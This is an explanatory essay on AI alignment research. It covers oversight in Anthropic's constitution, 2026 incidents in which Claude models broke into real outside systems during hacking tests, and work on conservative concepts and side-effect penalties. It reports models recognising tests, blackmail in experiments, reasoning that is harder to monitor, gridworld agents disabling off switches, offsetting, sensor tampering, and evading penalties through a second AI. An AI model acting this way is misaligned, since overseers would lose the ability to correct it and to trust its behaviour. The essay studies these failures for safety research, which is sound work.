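The advice in those chats followed Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic published a new version in January 2026. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the document mostly explains the reasons for good conduct and keeps firm rules for a few especially high-stakes cases. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because training may have left it with mistaken beliefs or bad values.

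The priority on oversight is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from a genie, but Anthropic teaches it using Christiano's approach. Even the firm rules work only as well as the model has learned them, unless a separate program enforces them. In one experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model had applied what it learned to a new case, though far from every time.

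Earlier training also affects what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave, then trained them on examples. Two models that received identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. Yudkowsky's barrels posed the same difficulty, since the observed answers fit more than one rule for the next case. Developers can use the documents to influence which rule a model adopts, but they first have to notice that the examples allow more than one.

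More recent results also favour learning. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Existing benchmarks could measure all ten failures, so the agents had a reliable score to improve.

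Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging about training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey said in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the other results, since particular methods can generalize well even if most don't. But it means that one method's success is only weak evidence that the next will work.

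### Dangerous steps within a human order

Some failures in 2026 happened while models were carrying out tasks that people had chosen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

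A human order does little to protect against this, because the harmful decisions came after the order. A genie that consulted its operators about every new system might have avoided the break-ins, but it would have been slower, as Christiano described. A pseudo-genie might also have avoided them, if it had correctly predicted the operators' answers despite the false information they had given it.

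Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed more closely. The search could have missed some incidents, since an earlier and much smaller one, also by AI agents, missed one of the four.

### Much stronger systems

Both men were arguing about AIs more capable than their supervisors, and tests may become less informative as models approach that point, partly because models can recognize a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, discusses work by Lindsey's team on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0 percent on a measure of misbehaviour. When the team altered the model's internal activity to make it less inclined to treat the situation as a test, the figure rose to about 8 percent. Yudkowsky is most concerned with the case in which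 the AI knows that its actions are real and that nobody can undo them. Developers can't safely create that situation, and imitating it convincingly becomes harder as models get better at recognizing imitations.

Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

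Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods will work at larger scales. They also say that the methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat for reward if its training encourages cheating, and that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose catastrophic action. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, wrote that he considered most current language models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

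## Specifying the task through examples and conservative concepts

An AI must learn what an order means before it can carry it out, and for many jobs people would find it easier to give examples than to write a definition. In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed eight research problems for MIRI in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and three of them concern what can go wrong when an AI learns its task from examples. The AI may try to get the right image on its camera instead of the right result in front of the camera. The examples may fit several meanings, and the AI may settle on the wrong one. Or it may make something that fits the examples but is so odd that nobody would want it.

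MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a talk Jessica Taylor gave that year, sets out three assumptions behind the agenda: that future AI would probably look like a more powerful version of existing machine learning, that AGI might arrive within a couple of decades, and that building a task-directed AGI was a good idea. Taylor wasn't confident of all three, but she thought them plausible enough to justify the work.

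### Environmental goals

Suppose the order is to put a sandwich in a room. The designers could train the AI by placing objects on a scale in front of a camera and labelling the readings from food as good. Or they could have a person press a button whenever there is food in the room. Neither method fully conveys the order, because a printed photograph and a rock of the right weight could produce the same readings as food, and the person could be fooled into pressing the button. The robot that put its block where it only looked slotted exploited the same kind of gap between what was observed and what was wanted. More sensors would make cheating harder, but a capable enough AI might fool them all at once.

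Taylor and colleagues proposed defining the goal inside the AI's own model of the world. Each possible state of the world, *S*, is a very long list of numbers in that model. A person puts a real sandwich in the room while the AI watches, and the designers record which state the model then arrives at. They call this state *G*. A function φ compresses any state into a short list of numbers, and the utility of a state is

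$$U(S)=-\lVert\varphi(S)-\varphi(G)\rVert^{2}$$

The double bars stand for the distance between the two short lists. Utility is 0 when the lists match and falls as they move apart, so it depends on what φ keeps. The proposal is for φ to keep whatever helps predict what the AI will observe next, given any action it might take.

Suppose φ keeps just two numbers. The first is 1 if the camera shows a sandwich now, and the second is 1 if the camera would still show a sandwich after the AI moved the camera to the side. For *G*, both numbers are 1.

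| State | What the AI has done | Camera now | Camera after moving | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Put a real sandwich in the room | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | Put a photograph in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and tricked the person into pressing the button | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | Unplugged its sensors and plugged in a simulation of the room with a sandwich | 1 | 1 | 0 |

States A and B look the same at first, but moving the camera to the side would show that the sandwich in B is a sheet of paper. Distinguishing the two states in φ therefore helps predict future observations, and the AI prefers the real sandwich. State C is harder because the simulation, known as a *delusion box*, responds to every action as the real room would. When the AI "moves the camera", it sees the side of a simulated sandwich, so no prediction about future observations can distinguish C from A.

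An AI asked for a sandwich would have little reason to program a virtual world instead, since making the sandwich is easier. But if the order is to cure a disease, programming the virtual world may be easier.

To rule out state C, the agenda suggests taking the past into account. Just before the AI enters the simulation, it can still back out and look at the empty room, so φ is far from its value in state A. For C to score as highly as A, φ would have to jump far in a single step. If the designers allow only a φ that changes slowly, its value in C has to stay close to its value the moment before, and therefore far from its value in A. Taylor and colleagues wrote that this needed more work. One possible difficulty is that an AI might make the switch gradually, for example by mixing more and more simulated frames into the camera's feed.

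In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) proposed a test for any solution. Researchers would build a program that could fool its own sensors or make fake objects, and show that it still went after the real thing.

The problem may get worse as an AI learns more about people. In an example from *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, one person puts objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. She slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. If she gave 1,000 labels and slipped once, the rule "strawberry" explains 999 of them, while "whatever gets the button pressed" explains all 1,000. A program that looks for the rule with the fewest errors will choose the second rule once it understands buttons and people well enough to consider it.

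Experiments would confirm the mistake. The AI could make a plastic strawberry, see the woman press the button, and conclude that plastic strawberries count. Its designers could forbid it to learn any rule that depends on her or the button, but its concept of a strawberry might then become so complicated that it included an implicit account of what fools her. One suggestion is to let the AI learn the concept reasonably well and then prevent the concept from becoming more complicated.

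Later work has looked for the right object inside a model that already predicts well. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* tries this in a simple world, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. The object to find is a glider, a pattern that travels across the grid. The hope is that the same ideas would pick out a strawberry in a model of real physics.

### Ambiguous examples

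In an old machine learning story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The network did very well, but only because it had learned to recognize bright pictures. Someone noticed that the photographs of tanks were taken on sunny days and the photographs of empty forest on cloudy ones.

The tank story probably never happened, but it still illustrates the problem. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, which contradict each other about the weather, the tanks and what the network had learned. The story likely began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. The MIRI agenda describes a network that sorted Soviet tanks from American ones, but the 1992 account it cites, quoted in *Detecting Tanks*, is about tanks among trees.

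A person who saw those photographs might notice that "tanks", "sunny days" and "bright pictures" all fit, and ask which was intended. According to Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an AI should also ask, either in words or by producing a picture that fits only some of the meanings, such as a tank under a cloudy sky.

Asking the user about borderline cases is not enough. An AI that already identifies tank pictures by their brightness might show its user random patterns of dots at medium brightness. The confused user answers "not a tank" each time. The AI then concludes that a tank picture has to be brighter still, and never discovers that brightness is the wrong concept.

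"Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning comes closer to what Yudkowsky wanted. The program keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far, and it answers only when they all agree. For a tank under clouds, the tank hypothesis gives "yes" and the brightness hypothesis gives "no", so the program asks a person. In the simplest case, where people always answer correctly, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis. A program that starts with 1,000 hypotheses, one of them right, will ask at most 999 questions and never make a mistake.

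The guarantee fails if the right hypothesis isn't on the list. If a program has only "sunny" and "bright", both hypotheses predict a tank in a sunny picture of an empty forest, so the program won't ask. Taylor pointed out that an AI can't have a complete description of the universe among its hypotheses, so the right one will usually be missing. Efficient KWIK methods also existed only for small or simple sets of hypotheses, not for neural networks.

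Taylor was trying to get by with a weaker assumption. Let *P(f)* be the true probability that *f* is the right way to label things, and *Q(f)* the probability that the AI gives it. She assumed only that the AI never underrates a possibility by more than some factor *k*:

$$Q(f)\ge\frac{1}{k}P(f)$$

Her early results suggested that an AI could then classify fairly well while avoiding catastrophic mistakes, at least in some settings.

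One commenter on Arbital thought a moderately sophisticated AI could easily work out that its user might have meant tanks, and that the real question was whether it would be motivated to ask. Current language models lend this some support, since they can usually list several meanings of a vague request, though a software agent may still pick one and act on it without asking.

### Narrow concepts

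An AI can ask only about an ambiguity it has noticed. Conservative concepts are meant to protect people from the ones that neither they nor the AI noticed. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains the idea with numbers. Someone has a category in mind and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. Several rules fit those answers:

| Rule | Numbers it admits | New ones |
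|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | Everything from −1 to 9 to the power of 999, and beyond |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | None |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest rule, and it would do well on a test with more small numbers. It does badly when a program searches for an extreme case. If told to produce the largest number in the category, the program can always find a larger odd number, far from anything its user confirmed. Under either of the middle rules, it would produce 19. The last rule avoids wrong numbers only by excluding all new ones. A conservative concept is a compromise, a fairly simple rule that admits as few things as possible.

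How much simplicity to give up for narrowness is partly a matter of judgement. One reader doubted that a list of four numbers was more complicated than a rule about primes, since a program would first need to define "prime", and the rule would be simpler than the list only if there were more examples.

For physical objects, the agenda's example is an AI that has to make screwdrivers after seeing detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other things. The simplest rule that separates them may depend on shape but not size. Russell had warned that a system which optimizes some variables will often set the rest to extreme values. If small screwdrivers are cheaper, the AI will make screwdrivers too tiny to hold. The most restrictive rule accepts only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. The AI can't copy any of them as precisely as the scans record them, so it would report that it can't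 make a screwdriver.

Yudkowsky preferred burritos as an example, because a bad one can kill. An AI sees five burritos and five other things and has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the five other things was poisonous, the simplest rule for telling the two groups apart doesn't need to mention poison. The designers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it bad. The AI might then avoid botulinum but use ricin, and if they added a ricin example too, it might use radioactive iodine. To rule out every poison this way, they would have to think of them all in advance. But the five good burritos contain no poisons, including ones nobody thought of, so an AI that stays close to the good examples might avoid poisons without knowing they exist.

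The rule has to be about burritos, not pictures of burritos, because a poisoned burrito can look the same on camera as a safe one. Conservative concepts therefore depend on first solving the sandwich problem.

One reader asked whether this was just a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) with a heavy penalty for *false positives*, the things it wrongly lets in. The reply was that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives. A penalty works only on mistakes that show up in the training examples, and Yudkowsky was worried about examples that are ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed.

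### Conservative planning

An AI can also be conservative about its methods. If it were shown how people make burritos, it would buy ingredients and cook them, even if it could assemble a burrito out of atoms. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI watches people run around in a video game and then has to get a box to the end of a room. It can fly, but it plans a route on the ground because the people it watched stayed on the ground.

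This is meant as a second line of defence. If an AI's impact measure had a loophole that let it turn everything within reach into pink cars, its plan would include steps such as taking stars apart for material. No approved plan has ever included such a step, so the AI would not take it automatically. When an unusual step is the best option, the AI could flag it and let its users decide.

Conservatism makes an AI less useful, since it will reject some good sandwiches. It may also fail under a powerful search. Yudkowsky acknowledged that even a narrow category might contain a few dangerous members, which an AI looking for the cheapest or quickest one might find. He wondered whether the AI could treat an instance as suspicious if it was the only one in the category with the property the AI was searching for, but he expected this to get complicated, because any planned event is special in that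 it was planned.

### Methods the agenda considered

If we train a classifier on the scans and have the AI make whatever object the classifier most confidently calls a screwdriver, we may not get a screwdriver. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that a classifier correctly labelled a panda with 57 percent confidence and changed it by an amount too small for a person to notice. The classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence. Researchers call such inputs *adversarial examples*. They arise because the classifier learned from ordinary pictures, and a search for high scores finds pictures on which nobody ever corrected it.

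*Adversarial training* adds these failures to the training set with correct labels. That requires people to judge thousands of weird objects, and they may not know whether something the size of a grain of rice is a screwdriver. According to Taylor and colleagues, models trained this way still had other adversarial examples.

In a *generative adversarial* model, an actor network makes objects and a critic network is trained to distinguish them from the real examples. The actor succeeds when the critic can no longer tell the difference. But detecting a difference is often much easier than avoiding one. If the AI doesn't have the exact shades of paint on the original screwdrivers, the critic can reject every screwdriver it makes, however good. MIRI also describes the opposite problem, in which the actor could make very strange objects as long as a weaker critic couldn't detect how they differed.

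*Dimensionality reduction* would remove the difficulty with the paint. A program reduces each screwdriver to a few important features, such as its length and the shape of its tip, and the AI has to match only those. But the program was usually another neural network, which might assign the right features to something bizarre. Taylor and colleagues hoped that *anomaly detection*, which flags anything unlike the training examples, would catch some of these cases. They suggested combining the two methods and then looking for the limits of the result. A detector also has to learn where the normal cases end, so a search may find gaps in it too.

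Taylor tried a different approach in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. From the example burritos, the AI learns a probability distribution *b* over possible burritos. It can make only some of these, the feasible set *f*, so it picks one at random from *b*, restricted to *f*. It doesn't look for the best burrito, and so has less reason to end up at an edge. The method also gives a warning when the AI's options are unlike the examples, in the form of an unnaturalness score:

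$$-\log P_b(B\in f)$$

Here *B* is a burrito drawn at random from *b*. With base-2 logarithms, the score is 3 if the AI could make one in eight of the burritos that *b* produces, and about 20 if it could make only one in a million.

*The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* (2017) describes how the wrong burrito can get the better score. Suppose a burst of cosmic rays had raised the level of carbon-14 in all food when people made the examples, and the level has since fallen. Every example is slightly radioactive, no ordinary burrito can match them, and the unnaturalness is infinite. Suppose the AI can then use tiny machines that filter out some of the ordinary carbon. If bits of foil had got into some of the examples, *b* allows for a little metal, so a burrito full of machines is unlikely but possible. The score improves because the AI gained the option its designers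 most wanted to exclude. The case is far-fetched, but any accidental feature of the examples could have the same effect.

Theorists are still working on learning from positive examples alone. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees random members of a category and is then tested on randomly drawn cases. An AI that learns what a burrito is from examples and then makes one faces a harder test, because it chooses what to make and may choose something that would almost never come up at random.

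### Christiano's burrito judge

Christiano thought much of this work was unnecessary. In March 2016 he distinguished two things that people might mean by getting an AI to make a burrito. They might hope that it extends the concept from a few examples in the way they intended, and he felt hopeless about that. Or they might define a burrito as whatever some real process for identifying burritos would accept, given enough time. The AI then earns its reward when that process accepts its burrito. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, any good learner will learn it and stick to it without built-in conservatism, because that is the reliable way to be rewarded.

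Yudkowsky replied that making a sixth burrito much like the first five seemed far simpler than defining an ideal judge, who would have to recognize every poison that people could detect with unlimited computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a machine that the AI could never seize and whose builders already knew about every poison.

Christiano thought the judge needed a modest lead over the AI, and he gave reasons to expect it could keep one. The judge could examine a plan before the AI carried it out, look at the AI's internal computations, and change the AI's training to make those computations easier to understand. It also wouldn't have to check everything. If it checked one burrito in 100, and used 50 times as much computing power on the check as the AI used to make that burrito, the total computing power would rise by only half.

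They also disagreed about what an AI should do when it has several ideas of what a burrito is. One suggestion was that it should make whatever is most likely to be a burrito, taking all those ideas into account. The reply was that this might still lead to an extreme. If the bad examples were stale and the good ones fresh, the AI might keep reducing staleness until the burrito was fresher than any real one. Or it might find a weird object whose appearance makes people absolutely certain it is a burrito.

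Christiano was right that a good enough judge would make conservatism much less important, but such a judge would be at least as hard to build, and he admitted that it would require solving several big research problems. A judge trained on examples would have the same gaps as any other classifier, and rewarding an AI for the judge's approval would encourage it to look for them. Yudkowsky's proposal at least offers some protection against poisons that the judge would miss.

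### Classifiers and generators in 2026

Adversarial examples remain a problem ten years later. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 image classifiers trained to resist them with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The most robust model classified 62.12 percent of the attacked pictures correctly. On unaltered pictures it scored 78.80 percent, against 91 percent for the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, the best accuracy under attack was 75.28 percent. The newest of these models dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

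Programs that detect unusual inputs do well when the inputs are very unusual. Researchers score them with a measure called AUROC, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation (*Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). *AOE* (2026) reports results for detectors trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Two established methods scored 0.92 and 0.96 at picking out photographs of house numbers. When the unusual pictures came from CIFAR-10, which have the same size and style but show other categories, four methods scored between 0.75 and 0.78. A score of 0.78 means that a detector shown one normal picture and one unusual picture rates the normal one as more unusual 22 times in 100. Detecting a poisoned burrito is much more like the second test, because the burrito resembles the good examples in almost every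 way.

Generating typical instances has become easy. A current image generator asked for a screwdriver will normally produce a picture of an ordinary one of a sensible size. It has learned from so many pictures that one word conveys more than the 10,000 scans would have, and it draws from what it has learned without searching for an extreme. This is close to what Taylor was aiming for with burritos. However, a screwdriver in a picture doesn't have to work, and people often want the cheapest or strongest instance instead of a typical one, in which case they have to search among the generator's outputs.

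Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, ran a search of this kind. They used BigGAN, an image generator from 2019, and four classifiers trained to resist attack. For each image, they chose two classifiers and two categories, such as lion and race car. They then searched BigGAN's inputs for an image that one classifier confidently classified as a lion and the other as a race car. They showed 1,008 of these images to 60 people, who picked one of the two labels.

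Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time, about what guessing would give. The average had to be 50 percent, because the two classifiers disagreed about every image and only one could match each answer. One classifier could still have matched people far more often than the others, but none did. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86 percent of the time, so the images weren't simply confusing. Another 17 robust classifiers, which the researchers had not used in the search, agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 81.3 percent agreement between people.

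So the search still found the classifiers' mistakes, even though the generator produces mostly natural pictures. BigGAN is old, and the researchers had it blend two categories, so a modern generator asked for a single ordinary object might leave fewer mistakes to find.

The tasks that MIRI cared about most may have no typical instance to copy. An AI ordered to design the first device for copying researchers' brains has no earlier device to learn from, and a conservative planner would have to flag nearly every step. AXRP's podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses research on the opposite skill, extending a concept sensibly when the world changes. One example is an AI that can recognize hot dogs and then sees a new combination of sausage and bread.

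## Limiting side effects and keeping the AI stoppable

A conservative concept restricts what an AI makes, but the AI can still damage other things while making it. It might cook an ordinary burrito and flood the kitchen. Its designers could try to list every kind of damage they want to prevent, but they would probably leave something out, as Mickey did. An impact measure instead penalizes the AI for changing the world more than its task requires. If the measure works, the AI avoids the flood because a flood is a big change, even if nobody told it that floods are bad.

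Arbital's *Low impact* explains why limiting an AI's overall impact might be easier than listing bad side effects. Which changes are bad depends on everything people value, and a list offers no protection against damage that the AI only later becomes able to do. The idea of a large change might have a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training. People also agree more about how large a change is than about whether it is good. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, remark that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a high-impact act, whether or not they approved of it. An AI that overestimates its impact is also fairly safe, since the mistake only makes it less useful.

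But the size of a side effect depends on what we value. In an example from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, an AI's work puts the Earth slightly off balance, which shifts the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would be a far smaller effect if size were measured by the mass displaced. The designers therefore have to tell the AI which things count. They may not have to tell it which arrangement of those things is best, and most of the hope for this approach depends on that.

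### Subtracting impact from the task score

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the AI a utility function with two parts:

$$U=u-\mu R$$

Here *u* is the score for the task, *R* is the penalty for impact, and μ sets how much the penalty matters. *R* has no maximum, but they wanted *u* to have one that the AI could get close to fairly easily, so that no success at the task could outweigh unlimited impact.

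The AI also needs another world to compare its own with. Armstrong and Levinstein chose the world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. To keep this from being impossible, they suggested sending the start signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. Taylor and colleagues described the comparison in terms of a *null policy*, under which the AI does nothing. If π is a plan, ∅ the null policy and *V* a summary of the state of the world, the score becomes

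$$U(\pi)=u(\pi)-\mu\,D\big(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\varnothing)\big)$$

where *D* is the distance between the AI's two forecasts of *V*. Armstrong and Levinstein would fill *V* with millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. None of these matters much here, but an AI that was taking over the world would find it hard to leave them all undisturbed.

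The penalty compares forecasts because small actions can have enormous effects that nobody could predict. Suppose an AI serves an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits on election day, and this swings a very close election. The AI couldn't have foreseen the result, so its two forecasts are nearly the same and the penalty is close to zero. Arbital raises the concern that the same rule might permit an AI to release a poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. The poisoning would be penalized if the summary *V* included the total number of deaths, so a lot depends on what goes into *V*.

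Choosing μ, the weight on the impact penalty, is also hard. The designers could start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this unsafe, because one small step might take the AI from doing nothing to carrying out a dangerous plan. Suppose the AI can paint cars with ordinary paint, for a task score of 0.9, or with self-copying machines that never miss a car, for a score of 1. If the impacts are 3 and 50, the AI chooses ordinary paint for any μ between about 0.002 and 0.3. If they are 45 and 50, no value of μ makes it choose ordinary paint, because it does nothing above 0.02 and uses the machines below 0.02.

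The second case is plausible. The mere news that an AI had painted the world's cars might affect economic policy and the future of AI research, whichever paint it used. Armstrong and Levinstein considered this the central failure of adjusting μ, since for some tasks every useful action has a large impact.

### The locked house

Even with a suitable μ, the penalty also applies to the good that the task was supposed to do. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an AI that builds someone a house. Suppose the finished house earns 1 point, μ is 0.1 and the construction has an impact of 2. The owner's new life there, with a different job and different shops, adds another 5 to the impact. The AI would score 1 − 0.1 × 7 = 0.3 if it let the owner move in, so it builds the house and locks the owner out, which scores 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8.

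An AI told to cure cancer could lower its penalty in the same way, by killing enough people to keep the world's death rate where it was. Arbital calls this *offsetting*. The penalty also gives an AI a reason to make the rest of the world match the forecast for the null policy. It might install a weather-control system so that its later actions don't disturb the weather. It might alter its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing, or spread across the galaxies to keep everything there in its expected state.

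An AI might also hide effects from itself. Naiff and Goel point out that because it calculates the penalty with its own model of the world, it has an incentive to change the model until its impact looks small. They think this incentive is stronger than the one to fake a reward, because a lower penalty leaves the AI free to pursue its real goal. They found very little research on the problem.

One repair is to exempt whatever follows from the completed task. The owner moves in because the house is finished, so moving in would be exempt. But if the house is badly built, its collapse also follows from its completion, so that would be exempt too. If the pink paint contains self-copying machines, everything they do after the car is pink would also be exempt. The money spent on bricks would not be, because it doesn't follow from the finished house, although the owner presumably accepts that cost.

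Arbital considers exempting only a task's typical consequences from the limit on side effects. An AI told to paint a car pink could let people see the new colour, which most ways of painting the car do, but could not release machines that kill the neighbours, which few ways do. This works less well for an order to shut down a nuclear power plant, because the exemption would allow a typical release of radioactivity, which nobody wants.

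Armstrong and Levinstein tried to allow one particular large effect while forbidding the rest. In their example, people aiming a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth ask one AI for the horizontal coordinate and another for the vertical one. Each AI cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses even with the correct coordinate from one AI, so giving it has little impact. Both AIs therefore give the correct coordinate, and the laser hits. The method depends on neither AI finding out that the other is running. If they were robots that could meet, their behaviour would be hard to predict.

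Two AIs can also defeat an impact penalty by accident. Armstrong noticed that if each AI would take over the whole job when the other stopped, each could calculate that its own inaction would change almost nothing. Each would then count its own impact as near zero, even though together they transformed the world.

A more modest use of an impact measure avoids some of these problems. The operators approve a short list of effects they want, such as the owner moving in, and the AI either minimizes all other effects or lists them for the operators from largest to smallest. The ordering would help when the AI has flagged more effects than the operators can check, but they would still have to recognize a bad effect when they saw it.

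### The sushi and the vase

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues reproduced some of these failures in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. They traced some to the choice of comparison world and others to the way of measuring distance from it.

In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The program earns 50 points for reaching a certain square and nothing for touching the sushi. If the penalty for side effects compares the present with the starting state, an eaten dish counts as a change, so the program takes the sushi off the belt before the customer can eat it. This is a small-scale example of an AI preventing changes in the world to avoid a penalty.

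Comparing the outcome with a world in which the program never acted fixes this but causes offsetting, where the program undoes what it was rewarded for doing. In another gridworld, a vase is about to fall off a belt and break, and the program earns 50 points for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so the program is penalized for every step in which the vase is whole. If the penalty is 1 point per step and 18 steps remain after the rescue, the program loses 18 points by leaving the vase alone. With several of the penalties tested, the program collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

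A third choice, *stepwise inaction*, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The program is penalized once for the rescue, and later comparisons include the intact vase. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after someone puts it on a belt, the program predicts what would happen if it did nothing for some time after each action. Stepwise inaction avoided both failures, but it can leave some side effects unpenalized. A car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing, so an AI driver gets no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway.

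For the distance, Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*. It measures how many situations the program could have reached from the comparison state but can no longer reach as easily:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Here *s*ₜ is the current state, *s*′ₜ is the comparison state, and 𝒮 is the set of all states. *R(x;s)* is between 0 and 1 and measures how easily the program can get from *x* to *s*.

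Their box gridworld shows why the number of lost options matters. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the program can either push it sideways or push it down into a corner, where it will be stuck. Pushing it into the corner gives the shorter route. Neither push can be exactly reversed, because the program ends up on the other side of the box. A penalty based only on whether the program can return to the comparison state is therefore the same for both. If there are ten possible states, and the sideways push makes one of them unreachable while the corner push makes six unreachable, relative reachability gives penalties of 0.1 and 0.6.

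In the experiment, the program earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. The researchers rated its behaviour from 0, for pushing the box into the corner, to 1, for taking the safe route. It scored 0 both with no side-effect penalty and with the simpler one, but close to 1 with relative reachability. Calculating relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, so a world with a million states would need a trillion comparisons.

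### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. A robot that breaks an expensive machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the goal its designers should have given it. So they gave their program a set of extra goals, which they generated at random, and penalized any action that changed how well it could achieve them. They called the method *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). The reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

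$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

*R* is the ordinary reward, and λ has the same role as μ. *Q*ᵢ is the highest expected score the program could get on extra goal *i* after taking the action, and ∅ here means doing nothing for one step.

The vertical bars mean that gains are penalized as much as losses. This matters when the program has an off switch. A program that disables the switch can do more towards almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone does nothing to stop it. In the tests by Turner and colleagues, relative reachability and a version of AUP that counted only losses both disabled the switch, while the full version left it alone. However, the full version also discourages changes that people would welcome.

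When the penalty was based on only one step of lookahead, the program still disabled its off switch. Suppose an extra goal gives 1 point for every step the program stays on, and each later step counts for 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the program can still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty is based on a difference of only 1. If disabling the switch is instead compared with doing nothing for several steps, the program is shut down in the second case, and the difference is about 250.

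With this correction, AUP avoided side effects in all five gridworlds, which also included a box, a vase and a person the program could bump into. It used 30 random goals by default, though as few as five could be enough. This is some evidence that different goals depend on the same things. But none of the gridworlds contained anyone the program could deceive or anything it could build.

The penalty counts only what the program itself can achieve, so an AI could get around it by building things. Naiff and Goel describe Armstrong's argument that an AI could create a second AI outside its control and leave that one to gain power. Convincing a person to do the work might also get around the penalty. The billions of measurements in *V* are less vulnerable to this trick, because they register a change in the world no matter who causes it.

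### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. A program moves around the grid and earns points for building patterns in blue squares or removing red cells. Green patterns earn nothing, but a program pursuing points can easily wreck them, and the damage can spread. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the program.

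In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They used a single extra goal, which a neural network derived from what the program saw while moving at random, and compared the results with those of the same learning method without a penalty.

| Job | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
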